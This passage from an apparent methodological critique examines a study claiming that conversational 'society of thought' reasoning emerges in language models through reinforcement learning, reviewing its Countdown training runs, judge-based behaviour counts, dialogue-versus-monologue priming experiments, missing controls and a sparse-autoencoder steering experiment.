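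The developers acknowledge that the "vivid reasoning patterns" people observe in DeepSeek-R1 "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and they warn that such patterns may lead users to trust the model more than they should. One of the published fine-tuning examples, a solution to a mathematics problem, contains the lines "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps." Both "wait" and "let me check" are among the signs that the study's judge used to identify a new perspective.

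This contradicts part of how Kim and colleagues interpret their results. They conclude that social reasoning emerges through reinforcement learning "rather than through explicit human supervision or fine-tuning", but people supervised the style of the reasoning used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1. That training also explains a difference in pronouns. The supplement reports that R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while DeepSeek-R1 more often writes "I". If "we" is a sign of collectivity, as Kim and colleagues suggest, DeepSeek-R1 is less collective than R1-Zero.

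Text can be conversational without being a debate among several voices, and nothing in DeepSeek's account suggests that the annotators invented personas or staged disagreements. The examples also started as R1-Zero's traces, so some of their self-questioning probably came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 may have learned by imitation what R1-Zero learned from reward, along with a friendlier style. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 can't separate these contributions.

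DeepSeek also gave DeepSeek-V3 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it is not an untouched baseline. Kim and colleagues note in the supplement that the human-written answers used in ordinary fine-tuning often leave out reflection and verification. This makes it more plausible that part of the measured gap comes from behavior DeepSeek-V3 lost in fine-tuning. They also used later releases of both models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose training may differ in further ways from the published recipe. No one can attribute QwQ-32B's larger differences to reward without knowing what Alibaba trained it on first.

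R1-Zero is better evidence for an effect of reward, since it had no cold start. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words in its output, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. So a large model came to use more words associated with self-correction even though its developers neither rewarded nor demonstrated them.

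The result is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek reports how often the words occurred without adjusting for length, and R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during the same training. At step 8,200, close to the surge in "wait", DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, and average length jumped. The base model had also seen plenty of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. According to the supplement, the model's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and this exposure lets it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

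Kim and colleagues' comparison supports attributing DeepSeek-R1's conversational style to DeepSeek's training as a whole, with reward contributing an unknown amount. If "spontaneous" means "not instructed", the style is plainly not spontaneous. Running the same judge on DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which differ only in reinforcement learning, would have come much closer to isolating the effect of reward.

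## The reinforcement learning run that rewarded only right answers and format

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of reward directly, though on a far smaller model. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters, using a reward that did not depend on how it reasoned. Because they ran the training themselves, they knew exactly what the reward covered and could count conversational behaviours during training.

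### The puzzle, the reward and the algorithm

In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a few given numbers, using each number once. The prompt contains, for example, the numbers 79, 17 and 60 and the instruction to "create an equation that equals 36". The model must put its work inside think tags and its final answer inside answer tags, with (1 + 2) / 3 given as an example of the form. The prompt doesn't mention dialogue, perspectives, checking or trying again.

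The reward was the weighted sum given earlier, 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format, with each part scored 0 or 1. Besides using the right tags, a correctly formatted attempt had to give a single answer in the form of an equation. For the puzzle above, the rewards work out like this:

| Attempt | Accuracy | Format | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79 − 60 + 17 = 36, in the right tags | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
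| 79 − 60 − 17 = 2, in the right tags | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A wrong answer without the tags | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The right answer, but no think tags | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The last row holds only if the checker can still find the answer. An attempt would score 1.0 whether it reached 79 − 60 + 17 after a page of internal debate or gave it immediately.

The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each step, the model wrote four attempts at each of 128 puzzles, and a program scored all 512. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the final score from an unfinished attempt. PPO made an attempt's tokens more probable where it did better than the critic predicted, and less probable where it did worse. Because the critic's prediction changes as the text grows, credit can differ from one token to the next, whereas the simplest form of reinforcement learning gives every token in an attempt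 the same credit. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, which is called clipping, and applies a small penalty to keep the model from drifting far from the base model.

The run lasted 250 steps, or 128,000 attempts, none longer than 1,024 tokens. Every ten steps, Kim and colleagues gave the model the same 1,024 puzzles, which they had kept out of training, and had the judge count behaviours in the model's traces.

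At the start, nearly every attempt failed. If one in a hundred succeeded, a training step would contain only about five right answers, and most of the reward the model could get at that stage would come from the 0.1 for format. So the model probably learned to use the tags first.

### What changed over 250 steps

Accuracy on the held-out puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%. Going by the study's chart, it was still only about 6% at step 40, so nearly all of the improvement came later. The behaviours developed as follows:

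| Behaviour | Course during training |
| --- | --- |
| Question and answer | Rose first and fastest |
| Conflict of perspectives | Rose next and kept rising |
| Perspective shift | Rose alongside conflict until about step 160, then fell |
| Reconciliation | Stayed low throughout |
| Verification | Rose steeply, together with question and answer |
| Backtracking | Rose after conflict |
| Subgoal setting, backward chaining | Rose modestly, then slowly declined |

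Kim and colleagues plot the average counts for this run but don't report the figures for any step, including step 0. Readers can only estimate the starting levels from the left end of the curves. This is a serious gap, because those levels are needed to judge whether the habit was there before training.

The curves also show timing only approximately, because Kim and colleagues smoothed them with an exponential moving average with a span of nine. If the span counts checkpoints, each plotted value is one-fifth the newest count and four-fifths the previous plotted value. This smoothing delays a steady rise by about four checkpoints, or 40 steps, and makes a peak appear late, so perspective shifts probably began to fall some time before step 160. The behaviours should still appear in the right order, since the same smoothing applies to all of them, but the delay makes it hard to tell whether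 conversation rose before or after accuracy.

Kim and colleagues attribute the fall in perspective shifts to the model learning to reach answers with fewer of them. That is plausible on its own, but conflicts kept rising over the same period. A model that needed fewer changes of approach should also have failed less often, and so had less to object to.

The 2026 study interprets the low count for reconciliation as a sign that the approaches in a trace compete instead of working together. A simpler explanation may be that a sum in the puzzle either equals the target or doesn't, so two failed sums leave nothing to reconcile. Even so, the run produced three of the four conversational behaviours but not reconciliation, in which an exchange of views leads to a shared conclusion.

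### PPO, GRPO and the final score

Kim and colleagues chose PPO because it is more stable across different settings. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. Kim and colleagues checked that the choice of algorithm made little difference to learning. After 250 steps, the reward score was 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO. The gap corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy, which is within sampling error even on 1,024 puzzles.

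The paper reports only the scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether conversation also rises under GRPO, the algorithm behind its leading example.

The PPO score of 0.5665 doesn't quite fit the reported accuracy of 58% either. If every answer had the right format, that score would mean an accuracy of (0.5665 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 52%. An accuracy of 58% should give a score of at least 0.58 if all the right answers had the right format, and 0.622 if every answer did. The 58% may be a reward score rather than an accuracy, or the two figures may come from different runs or different sets of puzzles. The discrepancy is small compared with the rise from near zero.

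### The traces from steps 40 and 120

Kim and colleagues print one trace from step 40 and one from step 120 to show how the model's reasoning changed. In the earlier trace, the model has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28. It lists ten options, such as 53 − 12 + 7 and 64 − 12 − 30, but never calculates any of them, and nine use numbers that aren't in the puzzle. It chooses 53 − 12 − 3 because it looks simple, but that equals 38. Addition and subtraction alone would have solved the puzzle, since 53 + 12 + 28 − 64 = 29.

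The judge counted one question with an answer in this trace and zero instances of every other conversational and cognitive behaviour, but the trace doesn't contain a question.

In the later trace, the model has to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It tries eight sums:

| Sum | Result in the trace | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (66 − 56) + 44 − 3 | Not 14 | 51 |
| 56 − (66 − 3) + 44 | Not 14 | 37 |
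| (56 + 66) + 44 − 3 | Not 14 | 163 |
| 56 − 66 + 3 + 44 | 37 | 37 |
| (66 + 44) + 56 − 3 | 164 | 163 |
| (3 + 44) + 56 − 66 | 37 | 37 |
| 44 + (66 + 56) − 3 | 163 | 163 |
| 56 − 66 + 44 − 3 | 31 | 31 |

The first four sums come in a single list, each followed by a remark that it doesn't equal 14. The judge recorded four questions with answers, four perspective shifts and four conflicts of perspectives for that list. It gave each of the other four sums one question with an answer and one conflict. The whole trace therefore scores eight questions with answers, eight conflicts and eight verifications for eight sums. The trace contains no question marks, and the closest it comes to a question is "How about we try a combination like this".

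Kim and colleagues report that verification rose "in lockstep" with question and answer, but the definitions make this result almost inevitable. One of the judge's examples of a question with an answer is "Let's try X...? This gives us Y". A remark that a sum comes to 37 and not 14 is easy to read as a correction, which counts as conflict, and it is also a clear case of verification. The judge may therefore largely have been counting the same lines twice.

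Guess-and-check could also produce the order in which the behaviours rose. A model that has learned to propose sums and work them out would score on question and answer, and it would score on conflict later, once it started marking results as wrong. These scores are for separate passages, though, while the judge scored whole traces for the curves, so the totals in the curves may be lower.

The change between the two traces is useful. At step 40 the model lists sums without evaluating them, and by step 120 it evaluates them, compares the results with the target and keeps going. A reward for right answers should favour this change. But a person working alone does the same thing, so it doesn't require a second voice.

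The more conversational lines in the later trace also change the model's approach less than their wording suggests. After five failures the model writes "It seems like we need to rethink our approach", which the judge scored as a perspective shift and a backtrack, but the next sum only rearranges one that the model has already tried twice. "Let's try another combination" introduces another repeat. Only "Maybe we can try using negative numbers" leads to a new sum, which is another mixture of addition and subtraction.

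The eight attempts cover only four different sums, and none uses multiplication or division. Addition and subtraction alone could not have worked, because 3 is the only odd number in the puzzle. Adding and subtracting all four numbers therefore always gives an odd result, and 14 is even. The model's conclusion is that the puzzle "might be impossible with the given numbers", although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it.

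A training attempt like this would have earned a reward of 0.1 at most. If the critic's estimate was higher than that by step 120, as it probably was, PPO would have made such text less probable. Successful traces may also contain many failed sums before the right one, so the reward didn't necessarily work against conversation. But neither published trace reaches a right answer, and a successful one would have better illustrated what the reward was selecting.

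### Two voices and their personalities

The judge found one voice in the trace from step 40 and two in the trace from step 120. In the later trace, it assigned all the arithmetic to one voice and the remarks about the search's progress ("We are still not finding a solution") to the other. The "we" hardly indicates a group here, since the second voice switches from "I can keep trying" to "we need to think" within one passage.

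The judge gave the voices these personality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Step 40 | Step 120, calculating voice | Step 120, evaluating voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Neuroticism | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Openness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

These scores don't match the study's main text, where Kim and colleagues contrast a methodical problem-solver with an exploratory trial-and-error thinker who is "high in Openness and Extraversion". In the table, trial and error belongs to the methodical voice, which scores low on both traits, and neither voice scores above 2.0 for extraversion. The main text also associates neuroticism with the reflection on whether the puzzle can be solved, but the evaluating voice has the same low neuroticism score as the other two. The figure caption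 calls the openness of the step-40 voice "moderately high", although its score is 1.5. Other parts of the caption do match the table, such as the higher agreeableness of the calculating voice.

The two voices at step 120 differ, on the study's measure of diversity, by 0.75 in openness, 0.5 in conscientiousness, 0.25 in both extraversion and agreeableness, and zero in neuroticism, the trait on which the released reasoning models stood out most. The text and the table may draw on separate readings of the same traces, but if so, the judge's personality ratings vary a good deal between readings.

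Kim and colleagues also don't report the average number of voices the judge found as training went on, so the claim that two personas had appeared by step 120 rests on one trace from each checkpoint.

### One run, with raw counts

The paper describes a single run of this experiment and reports no repeats with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the puzzles and the choice of tokens, so changing it shows how much a result depends on chance. The confidence bands around the curves presumably reflect differences among the 1,024 puzzles and can't show how a second run would have gone.

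How much it matters to rely on a single seed depends on the result. *SD-Search* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B five times to answer questions using a search tool, and the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a much larger model three times and found that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points. The form of the traces was steadier, with average lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words and all the reasoning in Greek each time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against claiming a two-point gain in accuracy, or the stability of a method, from a single seed.

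A rise from near zero to more than 50% is far too large to attribute to the random seed, and the increase in questions and conflicts would probably recur in another run too. The finer details, such as questions coming first and perspective shifts peaking around step 160, are less reliable because they could easily differ between runs.

Trace length is a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues adjusted for it when they compared released models, but they describe no such adjustment for this run and don't report how long the traces became. The published trace from step 120 is nearly three times as long as the one from step 40, counting each number and sign as a word. Length alone can't explain the difference, since conflicts went from zero to eight. But in Countdown, a longer trace is mostly a longer list of failed sums, so length and conflict are nearly the same thing. Counting behaviours per attempted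 sum would help show whether the model became more argumentative or just tried more sums.

The curves are weak evidence that conversation caused the improvement, because almost anything the model learned during the run would have risen along with its accuracy, including correct use of the tags. Kim and colleagues nonetheless write that the model caught up with a version that had first trained on dialogues "by adopting conversational behaviours".

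A better test would compare traces from the same checkpoint to see whether those with more questioning succeed more often. But a trace normally ends when it reaches a solution, so failed attempts will tend to contain more conflicts. Comparing only the first hundred words of each trace would avoid most of this bias.

### The missing control

Kim and colleagues never trained the same model with a reward unrelated to whether its answers were right. This control matters because reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior even when the reward is random.

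Shao and colleagues first showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improve considerably when trained with random or incorrect rewards, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on newer problems.

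Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that clipping favours text the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of computer code. If so, a reasoning habit became more common even though the reward contained no information about whether it helped. Others calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to explain this and point to the strength of the starting model.

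A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more generally that random rewards can make a behaviour more usable if the starting model can already produce it from the prompt.

None of this makes the rise in Countdown accuracy suspect. The model started near zero, and memorization is unlikely to explain how it came to solve more than half of a large set of number puzzles. But conversational behaviours could have become more common because the model settled into its usual way of working through a problem, whether or not that way leads to right answers.

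Simple controls could test this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used a random reward that gave 1 or 0 with equal probability, and an inverted reward that gave 1 only for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues could have run either with the same model, prompt and number of steps. A reward for format alone would be even more informative, since it would show how much conversation comes from learning to fill the think tags. If questions and conflicts rose just as much without any reward for accuracy, selection by right answers couldn't be the explanation, but the study's case would be much stronger if they stayed flat.

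### One base model and one puzzle

The study reports behaviour counts for only one base model, although both of its abstracts and the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues refer to "base models" in the plural. Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same reward, and they describe counting conversational behaviours every ten steps as part of their method. But for Llama they report only accuracy, which rose more slowly without prior fine-tuning than with it.

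The same is true of the second task, in which models judged 23,299 fact-checked political claims as true, half true or false. Kim and colleagues introduce it as a replication of their findings, but they give only accuracy curves for models with and without earlier training on dialogues. They don't report whether conversation increased in the models without that training.

Countdown suits the measure unusually well because the puzzle has no obvious method, most guesses fail and every failure is easy to recognize. A model that learns to solve it in writing will therefore produce many lines that look like objections. Sorting political claims offers far fewer chances to propose something and see it fail. A rise in conflicts on that task would have been much better evidence that reward favours exchanges between perspectives, and not just repeated guessing.

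### Which senses of "spontaneous" the run supports

The run supports the claim that the behaviours were not rewarded, since the reward formula has no term for them. The missing control leaves it uncertain whether they spread because they helped the model find right answers, but this sense of the word doesn't require that they did.

The researchers also didn't tell the model to use these behaviours. They prompted it only for its work and the answer, and in this version of the experiment they didn't show it any example traces first. On this point the small model is much better evidence than DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had people rewrite its training examples in a conversational style.

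The run doesn't show that the behaviours were absent before training. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by running the judge on the untrained model's answers to the same 1,024 puzzles. A low count at step 0 might not mean that the model lacked the behaviours, though. A base model that hardly ever solves the puzzle may also ramble, ignore the tags or stop after one guess, and any of these would keep the counts low even if the model could question and correct itself in other settings. Gandhi and colleagues, whose list of cognitive behaviours the study borrowed, had already reported that Qwen's base model does some checking and backtracking on Countdown before any reinforcement learning.

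## Fine-tuning on dialogue or monologue before reinforcement learning

In the run without example traces, conversation and accuracy rose together, but that doesn't show that conversation helped. Kim and colleagues tested whether it did by teaching some models to write dialogues before reinforcement learning, then comparing how quickly the models improved. This short round of fine-tuning on example traces is called priming. The method follows earlier work by Gandhi and colleagues, who primed models with cognitive behaviours.

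A positive result would support the study's explanation of why reward spreads the habit, but not the claim that the habit arises unprompted.

### The example traces

Three versions of the same base model went through the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. One had no priming, one trained first on dialogues, and one trained first on monologues.

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 3,600 dialogues, 1,200 each with two, three and four speakers. Kim and colleagues sampled 600 that reached the right answer, 200 for each number of speakers, and used 500 for training and 100 for validation. Qwen also wrote monologues with correct solutions to the same 600 problems.

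The paper illustrates both formats with a puzzle that asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4:

| Part of the trace | Dialogue | Monologue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Descriptions of an "extrovert mathematician" and an "analytical engineer" | A plan to try combining operations |
| First attempt | 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 × 4 = 20 | 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, then 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Reaction | One speaker objects that the target is 32, and the other offers to recalculate | "Let me verify", then the whole sum again |
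| Ending | A group consensus on (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 | The same sum as the answer |

Both traces include a check of the result, but only the dialogue contains a failed attempt. The prompts used to generate the data make such a difference likely. The monologue prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning inside think tags, while the dialogue prompt asked for thinkers with distinct personas, told them not to be too polite, and said that "disagreements can be helpful for the reasoning".

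The supplement prints three longer pairs of examples: one about common divisors, one about assigning outfits to fashion models, and one about people swapping coloured balls. None is a Countdown puzzle, although the paper describes the dialogues as solutions to Countdown problems. Either the training data included other kinds of problem or these examples come from a different set.

Only the dialogue about divisors contains a disagreement. One speaker wrongly rules out the pair 2 and 7, the other objects, and the first admits the mistake. In the dialogue about outfits, the speakers agree throughout ("Exactly", "Indeed"). In the one about balls, three speakers take turns reporting the swaps, following the same steps as the monologue. So some of the dialogues may be monologues divided among several speakers. By a rough word count, the three dialogues, including their persona descriptions, are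 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as the matching monologues.

Priming took only about 40 updates, with the model going through the 500 examples five times in batches of 64. Given only the problem, the model learned to reproduce the rest of the example, including the persona descriptions. Reinforcement learning then ran as it did for the unprimed model.

### Accuracy after priming

Kim and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen-2.5-3B and repeated it, with some changes, on Llama-3.2-3B. They give accuracy for the primed models at these points, and the unprimed Qwen figure is an estimate from their chart:

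| Model and training step | No priming | Monologue | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, step 40 | About 6% | 28% | About 38% |
| Llama, step 70 | Not stated | 5% | 11% |
| Llama, step 150 | Not stated | About 18% | 40% |

For Qwen, most of the early benefit came from fine-tuning on either dialogues or monologues. At step 40, the model fine-tuned on monologues was 22 points ahead of the one without fine-tuning, and the model fine-tuned on dialogues was another 10 points ahead.

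The 10-point gap is too large to be sampling error on 1,024 puzzles, but it amounts to a short delay. The dialogue-primed Qwen model gained about one point per step over its first 40 steps, so the monologue-primed model was probably only 10 to 15 steps behind. Going by the chart, the two ended up with nearly the same accuracy. The unprimed model eventually caught up too.

Unlike the Qwen curves, the Llama curves show no convergence by the end of training, and the dialogue-primed model was still far ahead at step 150. This difference explains an inconsistency in the paper. The main text says that models primed with dialogue "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", which fits the Llama results, while the caption to the curves says that "both eventually converge", which fits the Qwen results.

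Between steps 70 and 150, the accuracy gap between the dialogue-primed and monologue-primed Llama models grew from 6 points to 22, which Kim and colleagues describe as an increasingly striking divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to multiply the odds of whatever already works, so a small early lead can become a large one without any further advantage. Over those steps, the odds of a right answer grew about 5.4-fold with dialogue and 4.2-fold with monologue. The dialogue-primed model's odds were already 2.3 times as high as the monologue-primed model's at step 70, and were 3 times as high at step 150. Much of the later gap could therefore come from the earlier one. An early lead would be a weaker explanation if the monologue-primed model stayed at 18% permanently, because a model that only started late should keep improving.

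Chance matters more here than in the unprimed run because the result is a difference between runs, and the paper reports no repeats with other random seeds. A model that rarely solves a puzzle has few successes to learn from, so a few lucky attempts could make one run improve earlier. Dialogue did better than monologue in both Qwen and Llama, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but it would take three or more seeds per condition to tell how much of either gap is due to chance.

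### What else the dialogues taught

Because both sets of examples had the same problems and the same right answers, Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement. The design rules out the possibility that the dialogue-primed models simply saw more solutions, but the two sets differ in much more than the number of speakers.

The most important difference is probably that the dialogue about making 32 demonstrates guess-and-check, which Countdown calls for, while the monologue goes straight to the solution. A model that imitates such monologues may learn to commit to its first idea.

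As a hypothetical example, suppose each sum a model tries has a 5% chance of reaching the target. A model that tries four sums would succeed about 19% of the time, and one that tries eight would succeed about 34% of the time. Trying twice as many sums would nearly double the model's accuracy, whether it writes a monologue or a dialogue among four people.

Length could also contribute because a longer example gives the model more text to learn from, including more arithmetic. The persona descriptions add more text, and they often describe good habits. One character in the supplement likes to "double-check every step of their reasoning", a description that might encourage the model to check its work even if the character never spoke.

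Some differences may have put the dialogue-primed model at a disadvantage. Persona descriptions use some of each attempt's 1,024 tokens. The monologues also use the think and answer tags that the reward requires, while the dialogues in the Qwen experiment give each speaker a separate tag and end with a group solution. The paper doesn't explain how the scoring program handled this. If it required the usual answer tag, the dialogue-primed model first had to unlearn part of its format, and the dialogues helped more than the curves show.

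For Llama, Kim and colleagues merged all the speakers' reasoning inside one pair of think tags to make the lengths comparable. They don't report the resulting lengths, and removing tags alone would not shorten the conversation much. Llama was also trained on a different format from Qwen as a result, so Llama's larger advantage might come from the format or from the model.

The merged format, which has no separate tags for the speakers, produced the larger advantage, so clearly marked speakers don't seem to be necessary for it. Without the tags, a dialogue full of objections looks much like an ordinary trace in which one writer has second thoughts. However, the merged text may still have contained replies such as "You're right" that only make sense between two people.

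Kim and colleagues also argue that the benefit lies in the procedure and not "in the correctness of initial reasoning". The dialogues and monologues were all correct, so correctness can't explain the difference between their results, but it may still matter. Testing that would require training on dialogues with wrong answers. In the abstract on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues compare such dialogues only with "answer-only training", not with monologues, and the preprint reports no experiment with them. The preprint's comparison of correct dialogues with correct monologues is the better test of conversational form.

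### Dialogue in a larger model

*DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also compared dialogue with monologue, in the much larger QwQ-32B, and found that dialogue had little benefit on single problems. The researchers trained the model using PPO with a reward for matching the right answer. Their prompt asked for a conversation among characters, so the model was instructed to produce dialogue, even though the reward didn't score it.

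They then compared this model with the original QwQ-32B on single questions and on prompts that combined up to ten unrelated questions. The models answered each prompt 16 times.

| Benchmark | One question: original | One question: dialogue | Ten questions: original | Ten questions: dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
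| GPQA Diamond | 65.9% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

The original model did slightly better than the dialogue model on single questions, but the dialogue model led on all three benchmarks when three or more questions were combined. Shu and colleagues attribute the small loss on single questions to the change in reasoning style, and the gains on combined questions to more varied and more coherent reasoning.

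The gains may come more from keeping questions separate than from debate. The original model sometimes jumped between questions without finishing any, answered only the first, or tried to reuse its method from one problem on the next. In a version that Shu and colleagues trained from a base model, the characters discussed one question in a "Quantum Café", and a new cast discussed the next in a "Theoretical Physics Hall". A clear break between questions could help even if the characters never disagreed. The dialogue model had also received more reinforcement learning than the original, which might explain part of its lead.

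A Countdown prompt contains one puzzle, so the results on single questions are the closer comparison. They suggest that speakers and personas don't improve reasoning in general, but they don't contradict the priming experiment. QwQ-32B could already reason well, and a format that speeds up early learning in a small model may not help a large one that has finished training.

The two groups also disagree about what a monologue is. Kim and colleagues present QwQ-32B as one of two main examples of a society of thought, while Shu and colleagues use it as their example of monologue reasoning. Kim and colleagues interpret a "wait" as a new perspective, but Shu and colleagues interpret repeated hesitations of this kind as a wandering train of thought. By Shu and colleagues' standard, Kim and colleagues' comparison of explicit dialogues with monologues has little to do with how QwQ-32B reasons.

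### Transfer to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether dialogues about Countdown help a model learn an unrelated task. They primed Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on correct Countdown dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train them on the 23,299 political claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The researchers merged the site's six categories into three. "True" includes mostly true claims, and "false" includes mostly false claims and those rated "Pants on Fire", the site's label for the most ridiculous falsehoods.

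Early in training, the primed models improved faster than unprimed models. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefits of conversational structure carry over to other domains.

But this test had no models primed on monologues. The caption to the results calls the comparison condition "single-voice", but the supplement confirms that those models received no priming. For Qwen on Countdown, priming on monologues produced about two-thirds of the early advantage over no priming. It might have produced most or all of the advantage here too.

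Fine-tuning could easily help without teaching anything about conversation. Almost any 500 complete traces could teach a base model to finish with an answer. With only three possible answers, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so learning to give a valid answer would quickly raise accuracy. Debate seems less likely to help a small model decide whether a politician's claim about health insurance is true if the model doesn't know the relevant facts.

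The primed models may also have benefited from imitating a stronger model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues for this test, whereas the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the examples for the main experiment. Fine-tuning a comparison model on GPT-4.1 monologues about the same puzzles would have controlled for both the source of the examples and the fine-tuning itself.

### Separating speakers from search

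The experiment varied the number of speakers and the amount of trial and error together. Separating them requires two further sets of examples:

| | Goes straight to the answer | Tries, fails and corrects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One speaker | The study's monologues, judging by the published examples | Missing |
| Several speakers | Some of the study's dialogues, never tested separately | The study's other dialogues |

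The most useful addition would be monologues with as much backtracking as the dialogues. Researchers could make them by rewriting each dialogue in a single voice, keeping every failed sum, check and correction in the same order. They would leave out the persona descriptions, match the length in tokens and use the same tags in both versions. If models primed on these monologues learned as fast as those primed on dialogues, trial and error would explain the original result, while slower learning would mean that having more than one speaker matters.

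Testing dialogues that contain no mistakes would be easier still. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct has already written 3,600 dialogues, and researchers could sort the correct ones by whether any speaker changes approach. Fine-tuning on dialogues in which the speakers only agree would show what turn-taking contributes by itself.

Counting conversational behaviours in the primed models throughout reinforcement learning would also help, because Kim and colleagues report only accuracy for these models. The counts would be especially useful for the monologue-primed Qwen model, which almost caught up with the dialogue-primed one in accuracy. If it became more conversational as it caught up, that would support the idea that reward favours conversation. If it kept reasoning in monologue, conversation would not be necessary for reaching that accuracy.

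The study's measure makes this harder to settle. Since the judge tends to count corrections as conflict, it would count a monologue with plenty of backtracking as conversational. Kim and colleagues could then attribute the monologue's success to an implicit society of thought. To make the hypothesis testable, they would need to say in advance how such a society differs from one careful writer correcting mistakes.

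## Steering a "surprise" feature inside a model

Kim and colleagues also experimented on a reasoning model without training it further. When they strengthened one pattern in the model's internal activity as it wrote, it wrote more conversationally and solved twice as many puzzles.

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. The smaller model learned to reason at length by imitating that text, without any reinforcement learning of its own, and DeepSeek had partly engineered the conversational style of DeepSeek-R1. The experiment can therefore show what a feature does in a model that already reasons this way, but not how reward produced that way of reasoning.

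### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, a list of numbers called the activation holds what the model has computed so far. In this model the list has 4,096 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually because each usually helps to represent many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that describes an activation as a sum of a few items from a long list of features. Its first half, the encoder, gives each feature a strength, which is usually zero. Its second half, the decoder, uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

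x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction (itself a list of 4,096 numbers) and b is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many features at once. Each feature therefore tends to settle on something that recurs in text, and researchers work out what it is by reading passages that activate it.

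Steering adds one of these directions back into the model:

h′ = h + s·d.

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer (layer 15 in this experiment), d is the direction of the feature, s is the steering strength and h′ is what the later layers receive. A positive s pushes the model towards what the feature represents, and a negative s pushes it away. The model's weights stay the same.

### How Kim and colleagues chose feature 30939

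Their autoencoder has 32,768 features. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025), a page on a site for browsing such features, credits it to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Its configuration name there includes "800M-Slimpajama-0-OpenR1-Math-220k", which suggests that it was trained on general text and no reasoning traces. The team also released a version for the same layer that is named after the reasoning data.

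For each feature, Kim and colleagues sampled about 50 passages of general text that activated it and used a small language model to judge whether each passage was conversational. They kept features for which more than half of the passages were conversational and at least half of the activations fell within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked by hand feature 30939, which responds to tokens such as "Oh!" and which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". Of its passages, 65.7% were conversational, which puts it and roughly 330 other features in the top 1%.

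The researchers chose a surprise feature because work on human conversation treats surprise as a sign that contrasting perspectives have met. That is a sensible reason to test the feature. But in the discussion section they describe the feature itself as signalling a shift of perspective, although they identified it only from general text and not from the model's reasoning.

The feature is normally active on 0.016% of tokens, or about one in 6,000. Kim and colleagues added its direction at every token. The experiment therefore applied a constant push that never occurs in normal use, instead of strengthening the feature only where it was already active.

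### What steering changed

The model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles at each of seven steering strengths. It solved 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at +10 and 23.8% at −10. Kim and colleagues dropped the two extreme settings, +15 and −15, because steering that strong lowered accuracy.

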